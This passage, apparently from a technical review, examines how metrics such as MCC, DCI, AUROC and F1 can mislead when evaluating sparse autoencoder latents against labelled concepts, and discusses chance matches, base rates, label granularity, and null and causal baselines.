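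| What the SAE contains | Free choice | One-to-one | Free choice, uncorrelated test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for the first concept, the rest unrelated | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One latent for the first concept and nothing else | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two copies of the latent for the first concept | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Two identical latents, each the sum of both concepts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
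| One latent for each concept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is a special case of a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive. Suppose one latent is the first concept plus ε times the second, and another latent is the reverse. If the concepts vary equally and have correlation ρ, each latent's correlation with its main concept is:

r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε at 0.5, r is 0.89 when the concepts are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation ρ is 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, r also approaches 1, however much the latents mix the two concepts. The paper's first proposition is that correlation in the test data can give a mixed representation nearly the same MCC as a clean one.

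The simplest remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to test on data where the concepts vary independently, as Mueller and colleagues did. This is one of the main advantages of controlled text, because testers can rarely arrange it with natural text.

When the concepts must stay correlated, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², because a probe can undo a linear mixture and the score doesn't depend on ρ. But R² is 1 for any representation that a probe can read perfectly, including the model's original activations if the concepts are linear there. R² can therefore show that an SAE has kept the information, but not that any single latent matches a concept, and getting such latents is the reason for training an SAE.

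DCI's disentanglement score, by contrast, can be too low. It fell almost to zero for moderately mixed representations that had lost no information. It can also be too low for a perfect representation. If one quantity is the cube of another, a flexible probe can predict either quantity from either latent, so it may spread importance over both latents. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score is below 1 when this happens.

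### Unequal numbers of latents and concepts

The same metrics can fail to show that a representation has dropped some quantities. In the experiments, MCC stayed at 1 when a representation kept only one quantity out of ten, because MCC averages only over matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, DCI's disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 when a representation drops some independent quantities and keeps the rest cleanly. No latent helps predict a dropped quantity, so that quantity has no importance and doesn't count in the weighted averages.

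Their account of the experiments is less clear. One summary reports perfect disentanglement with nine of ten quantities lost, while another describes a steady decline. How the importances are scaled may matter. Mueller and colleagues scale them to add up to 1 for every concept, so a missing concept would add noise to the score instead of dropping out of it. Informativeness should fall in either case, which is a good reason to report it alongside disentanglement.

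SAEs usually have the opposite imbalance, with thousands of latents and a handful of labelled concepts, which can make MCC too low. For example, a representation might store an angle as its sine and cosine. The two latents together determine the angle, but neither correlates perfectly with it. In Joshi and colleagues' tests of such encodings, MCC was about 0.85 with two latents per quantity and 0.65 with ten, even though every quantity was fully recoverable.

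Adding latents can raise the disentanglement score even when the quantities are no better separated. For a linear mixture, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per quantity to 0.80 with ten, while the quantities stayed just as mixed. An SAE tested on four concepts has far more than ten latents per concept, so its size could explain some of the high disentanglement that Mueller and colleagues measured. Nobody has checked this, but it would be another reason why disentanglement didn't predict selective steering.

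Joshi and colleagues conclude that no single metric is reliable when latents outnumber concepts. They advise reporting several metrics, along with scores for a representation that has as many latents as concepts and for a random representation the same size as the SAE. Their study doesn't cover trained representations or discrete quantities, although most labels in SAE tests are yes-or-no. The directions of the errors they found therefore probably carry over to SAEs better than the sizes.

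### Searching thousands of latents

A large SAE also has many latents that could match a label by chance. If 16,384 latents have random values that are independent of a label, the correlation between any one of them and the label on 100 examples is typically about 0.1 in either direction. A correlation of 0.4 or stronger occurs about once in 27,000 tries, so there is a nearly even chance that at least one of the latents reaches it. The best correlation is therefore usually about 0.4 on 100 examples, compared with about 0.13 on 1,000 and 0.04 on 10,000.

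Joshi and colleagues approximate the best chance correlation among m latents on n examples as:

√(2 log m / n)

This gives 0.44 and 0.14 for the first two cases, slightly too high. The result depends only on the logarithm of the number of latents, so doubling the size of the SAE hardly changes it. Using ten times as many examples reduces it by about two thirds.

Their practical rule is that MCC becomes unreliable once m/n exceeds about 0.1. For a wide SAE, this is much stricter than the formula. Under the rule, an SAE with 16,384 latents would need more than 160,000 examples, but by the formula 10,000 are enough to bring the chance correlation down to 0.04. The rule reflects the small representations they tested. The most worrying scores, such as 0.83 for pure noise with half as many latents as examples, are consistent with cases of about ten latents and twenty examples.

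However, the formula assumes roughly normal data, and real latents are mostly zero. Suppose a concept occurs in 2 of 100 texts and each of the 16,384 latents fires on 2 texts at random. There are 4,950 possible pairs of texts, so about three latents will match the label exactly, with a correlation of 1. A small test set is therefore most misleading for rare concepts.

Allowing several latents per concept makes chance matches better still. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows that the best combination of four irrelevant variables can correlate very highly with a target. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives how large such correlations should be when there is no real relationship, which gives researchers an upper limit to compare their own result with. The same caution applies to a probe that uses the five latents that best predict a concept.

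The usual protection is to choose the latents on one set of examples and measure them on another, as Mueller and colleagues did, so that a latent that matched by luck has no advantage. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a more formal method called knockoffs. It creates artificial variables that are correlated with one another like the real latents but have no connection to the label, and keeps only the latents that do clearly better than their artificial counterparts. With sentiment as the label, 129 of 512 highly active latents in Pythia-70M passed, at a setting meant to keep false discoveries to about 10 percent on average.

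That guarantee depends on modelling the latents as normally distributed, which is doubtful for sparse values. Neither knockoffs nor a second set of examples can remove a shortcut in the data. For example, the latent for full stops that distinguished ChatGPT's texts from people's would also do so on new texts from the same source.

### Common and rare concepts

Concepts usually appear far more often in test sets than in ordinary text, so a test set can overstate a latent's precision on ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires on 95 percent of the inputs that contain a concept and 1 percent of those that don't. On a balanced test set, its precision is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.01), or 99 percent. If the concept occurs once in 1,000 inputs, then 100 of every 100,000 inputs contain it. The latent fires on 95 of those and on 999 of the other 99,900, so only 95 of its 1,094 firings are correct, a precision of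 about 9 percent.

| Score for the same latent | Balanced test set | Concept in 1 of 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The latent is the same in both columns. AUROC doesn't change because it depends only on how often the latent fires in each group. Accuracy improves, but it is useless here because a latent that never fired would score 0.999.

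The right-hand column is the one to use when reading a latent's firings in ordinary text. For comparing two SAEs, AUROC may be better because it doesn't change with the mix of examples. A tester can also use a balanced set to measure how often the latent fires with and without the concept, then calculate precision for any concept frequency, provided there are enough negative examples. If a latent never fires on 1,000 negatives, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the concept appears in 1 of 1,000 inputs and the latent catches 95 percent of cases, precision could then be as low as 24 percent.

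Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how 18 scores are affected by incorrect labels. They took units of language and image models with a known best label, then either removed half of the positive labels at random or added as many false ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs with both the label and a firing, divided by the number with either). Most failures occurred with rare concepts.

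AUROC for how well a unit detects a label is often high even when the label is too narrow. Suppose a latent fires on every pet, pets appear in 1 of 1,000 images, and the label covers only dogs, which are half of the pets. AUROC is above 0.999 because images of other pets are a tiny share of the negatives, but F1 is 0.67. The difference between average activations with and without the label, which sparse probing uses to choose latents, has the same weakness as AUROC.

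Correlation did best in a further test on units with known functions. This is compatible with Joshi and colleagues' warning about MCC, because the two studies tested different mistakes. Correlation can distinguish a good label from a randomly damaged one, yet still fail to distinguish a latent for one concept from one that mixes several when those concepts are correlated.

### Coarse and fine labels

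Oikarinen and colleagues also give an example that shows how the level of a label affects the verdict. There are six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One unit fires on the dogs and the cat. Treating it as a detector for four possible labels gives:

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
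| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If a unit detects pets but the concept list has "dog" and "animal" and not "pet", the unit looks like a mediocre detector of both. An SAE with separate, perfect latents for dogs and cats would also do badly on "pet" if the metric allowed only one latent per concept. Grouping latents, as Klotz and colleagues did with their photographs, solves this second problem, but no combination of latents can make up for a missing label.

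Automated interpretability can favour descriptions that are too broad because of how it samples texts, even though letting a language model choose the description seems to avoid the problem. Some well-known studies scored descriptions on a mixed sample, in which half were the inputs that most activate a unit and half were random. Suppose the description is "animals" and the unit responds only to dogs. The top inputs all contain animals, and few of the random ones do, so the test is unlikely to reveal the mistake. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels, correlation fell for 99.9 percent of units with ordinary sampling but for only 60 percent with the mixed sampling.

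### How many concepts, and which ones

Testing a few controlled concepts gives clearer results for each one but an imprecise average. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across concepts, the standard error of the average is 0.125 with four concepts and about 0.024 with 113. Mueller and colleagues' four concepts are therefore better for showing a mechanism, such as a concept split across ten latents, than for ranking two similar SAEs.

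This calculation treats the concepts as a random sample from a larger population, which they never are. AxBench's 500 concepts came from descriptions of an SAE's own latents, which favours SAEs. Gemma-2-9B may have no direction for some of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 concepts, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, so SAEs can score badly for lacking something that isn't in the model. Adding more concepts of either kind would make the average more precise without removing its bias.

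The frequency of the concepts also affects the result, because an SAE with too few latents has to leave some of them out. A latent for a feature that occurs with frequency p and strength s reduces the squared error by roughly ps². At equal strength, a latent for a feature that occurs once in 100 tokens reduces the training loss a thousand times as much as a latent for one that occurs once in 100,000. A narrow SAE should therefore learn the common features first, which is roughly what Korznikov and colleagues found with their planted features of unequal frequency.

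Testing an SAE on rare concepts largely measures its width, while testing it only on common ones can make a narrow SAE look complete. Reporting scores separately for common and rare concepts would show this effect. Separate scores are easy to compute on synthetic activations, where the frequencies are known, but harder on natural text, which may contain too few examples of the rarest concepts to score them.

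### Discoveries outside the list

When a test uses a fixed list of concepts, an SAE gets no credit for finding one that the list's author didn't think of. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) think this explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. In the large studies with negative results, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the researchers name a concept first and then try to detect it or steer towards it. Partly because of those results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. In the successes that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers use SAEs to find concepts that they don't have to name in advance.

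One example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, researchers at Anthropic studied how a language model completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model had written the second line. Few testers would have included "rabbit" in a list of concepts to look for at that point.

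The distinction is useful, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. The headline study comes from some of the same researchers, and the rabbit study used a method slightly different from an ordinary SAE. Peng and colleagues also grant that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts, and that some people consider steering towards known concepts the more important problem.

A natural objection is that every test needs a fixed list of concepts, because almost any latent will pass if a researcher can look at its firings and then decide what it should represent. Peng and colleagues' procedure meets this objection by fixing a single concept before the test. The SAE suggests the concept, then someone labels the data for it directly and checks whether it predicts the outcome. An unreliable latent does little harm here because the labels replace it, whereas in detection or steering its errors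 directly affect the result.

This evaluation still covers only the discoveries that researchers choose to follow up. It would be fairer to count how many of an SAE's suggestions fail and to give another method the same number of attempts.

A researcher who adjusts an SAE's width, sparsity or firing threshold until it does well on tense and sentiment may have fitted it to those two concepts, even if the test sentences are new. Choosing the settings on some concepts and reporting results on other, held-out concepts would reveal this. Oikarinen and colleagues did something similar when they set thresholds on 5 percent of the neurons and reported results on the rest. But a researcher who picks both sets of concepts uses the same idea of what is worth testing for each, so the held-out concepts can't reveal what the researcher overlooked.

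### Null baselines and causal checks

A null baseline is informative only if it is hard enough to beat. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) matched each latent in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M to the next token that was most over-represented when the latent fired, and accepted the match if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null latents, including random directions and latents that almost never fired, failed this test, so the test looked sound by that standard.

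The researchers then selected the 150 latents with the strongest matches from each of four layers, two in each model. They removed each latent's contribution from the activation and checked whether predictions of its token worsened more than other predictions. This happened for 45 percent of the 405 latents they could evaluate, compared with 0.5 percent of equally active controls. The matches were therefore informative, but more than half of those tested had no causal support. Some of these may still be correct, since a model can use several latents to predict a token and lose little when one is removed.

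*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, no correlation or probe computed on natural prompts alone can determine the effect of editing an activation. Natural prompts only show how a model's output varies with the activations they produce, so two models could behave identically on all of them and differently once an edit moves the activation in a new direction. Gradients supply the missing information. In tests on four language models and their SAEs, when removing one latent changed the output, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for probes. The probes probably scored below half because some of them read only the last token, and so predict no change for a latent that fires earlier.

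Matching the null more closely to the real latents makes the test harder to pass. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* used a small network that forecasts volatility from the prices of stock-index options. A standard analysis found five groups of concepts that were stable across random seeds. When the researchers compared the effects of the chosen latents with those of random latents from the same SAE, only the group describing how far an option's strike price is from the current price passed. Probes could still decode other concepts from the latents, so the SAE had encoded information whose effect on the forecast was no larger than that of random latents.

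*A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* applied a similar control to Gemma and Qwen models. It measured how much of a known intervention's effect a small set of SAE latents could reproduce, then did the same with random sets of the same size. High recovery alone was not evidence that the choice of latents was meaningful. In some RAVEL cases, random sets were enough to achieve it. Chanin's audit had found RAVEL's scores highly repeatable, but repeating the test with different seeds can't reveal this problem, because a random set of latents could score well every time.
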